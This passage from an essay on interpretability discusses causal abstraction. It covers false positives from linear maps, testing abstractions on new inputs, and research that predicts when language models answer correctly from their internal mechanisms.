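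Linear maps can also give false positives. They produced the parasite features, and they sometimes gave Pythia models a higher IIA than the models' own accuracy on the task, which suggests that the map itself did part of the computation. In the addition experiment, rotations were too weak to align the carry variable, and a slightly larger class of maps aligned it apparently through a spurious pathway, so neither class gave a clear result.

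It seems more useful to ask whether the rest of the network relies on what the map picks out. The redrawn map for the defective network does well by this standard, because B1 captures everything the next layer receives from its units. The map for the carry variable does badly, because the model adds almost as well without the space the map picks out. Linearity is then a reasonable starting assumption. In *Parasite Features*, Sutter and colleagues likewise support using more expressive maps when simple ones fail, provided researchers check for parasites.

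### Does the abstraction predict new cases?

Another remedy is to judge an abstraction by how well it predicts cases that were not used to construct it. Geiger, Harding and Icard argue in *How Causal Abstraction Underpins Computational Explanation* that questions about what a system computes are best studied together with generalisation and prediction. Testing on new cases directly addresses the theorem's trick, since a table of answers for known inputs has no entries for new ones. It also exposed the maps that failed on unfamiliar names.

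An algorithm with a carry variable predicts nearly all of Llama's answers to new sums, but so does the claim that Llama adds correctly. Correct answers alone therefore can't show that the model uses a carry. New swaps, or inputs that the model may get wrong, are more informative.

The main evidence that internal mechanisms help with such cases comes from Huang, Tao and colleagues (2025), in *Internal Causal Mechanisms Robustly Predict Language Model Out-of-Distribution Behaviors*. They tested two methods of predicting whether a language model's answer would be correct, in tasks that involved manipulating symbols, retrieving knowledge and following instructions. Counterfactual simulation checks whether the model realises the key variables of a proposed mechanism on each input. Value probing uses the values of those variables to make the prediction.

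They scored the predictions by AUC-ROC, the probability that a method ranks a randomly chosen correct answer above a randomly chosen wrong one. Guessing gives 0.5 and perfect ranking gives 1. Both methods scored highly on inputs like those used to develop them. On inputs of a different kind, they outperformed methods based on features chosen without regard to their causal role.

The defective network shows how an imperfect algorithm could help to predict errors, if we check where the algorithm fails to match the network. To predict whether the network will correctly handle an input that begins with (1,1), we copy its activations for that pair into a run whose correct behaviour we already know. The network then behaves differently from how the XNOR circuit predicts it would for a matching pair. The network has therefore not realised the variable "same" for this input, so we should expect a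 wrong answer.

Huang and colleagues predicted whether answers were right, which is easier than predicting what a wrong answer will be. Their result also doesn't show that only the mechanisms they used would have worked. But there is no obvious reason why a parasite feature or a memorised table would keep predicting errors when the inputs change, so this kind of success is better evidence than another high score on familiar swaps.

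How well an abstraction fits new inputs also bears directly on autonomy. The claim that low-level details make no further difference covers untested cases as well as tested ones. Suppose one abstraction has an IIA of 100% on familiar inputs but only 50% on new ones, and another has 90% on both. If more than a fifth of future inputs are new, the second abstraction will be right more often, despite its imperfect fit on familiar inputs.

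The imperfect abstraction will also depend less on the low level than the perfect one. To repair the perfect abstraction, a researcher has to go back to the activations and extend the map whenever an unfamiliar input arrives. The imperfect abstraction's map and rules stay the same, and its error rate is known in advance. It isn't fully autonomous, because a researcher still needs a further check to identify the one case in ten that will go wrong. But in the other nine, its variables are enough to predict the outcome, even for inputs nobody had seen when the map was drawn.
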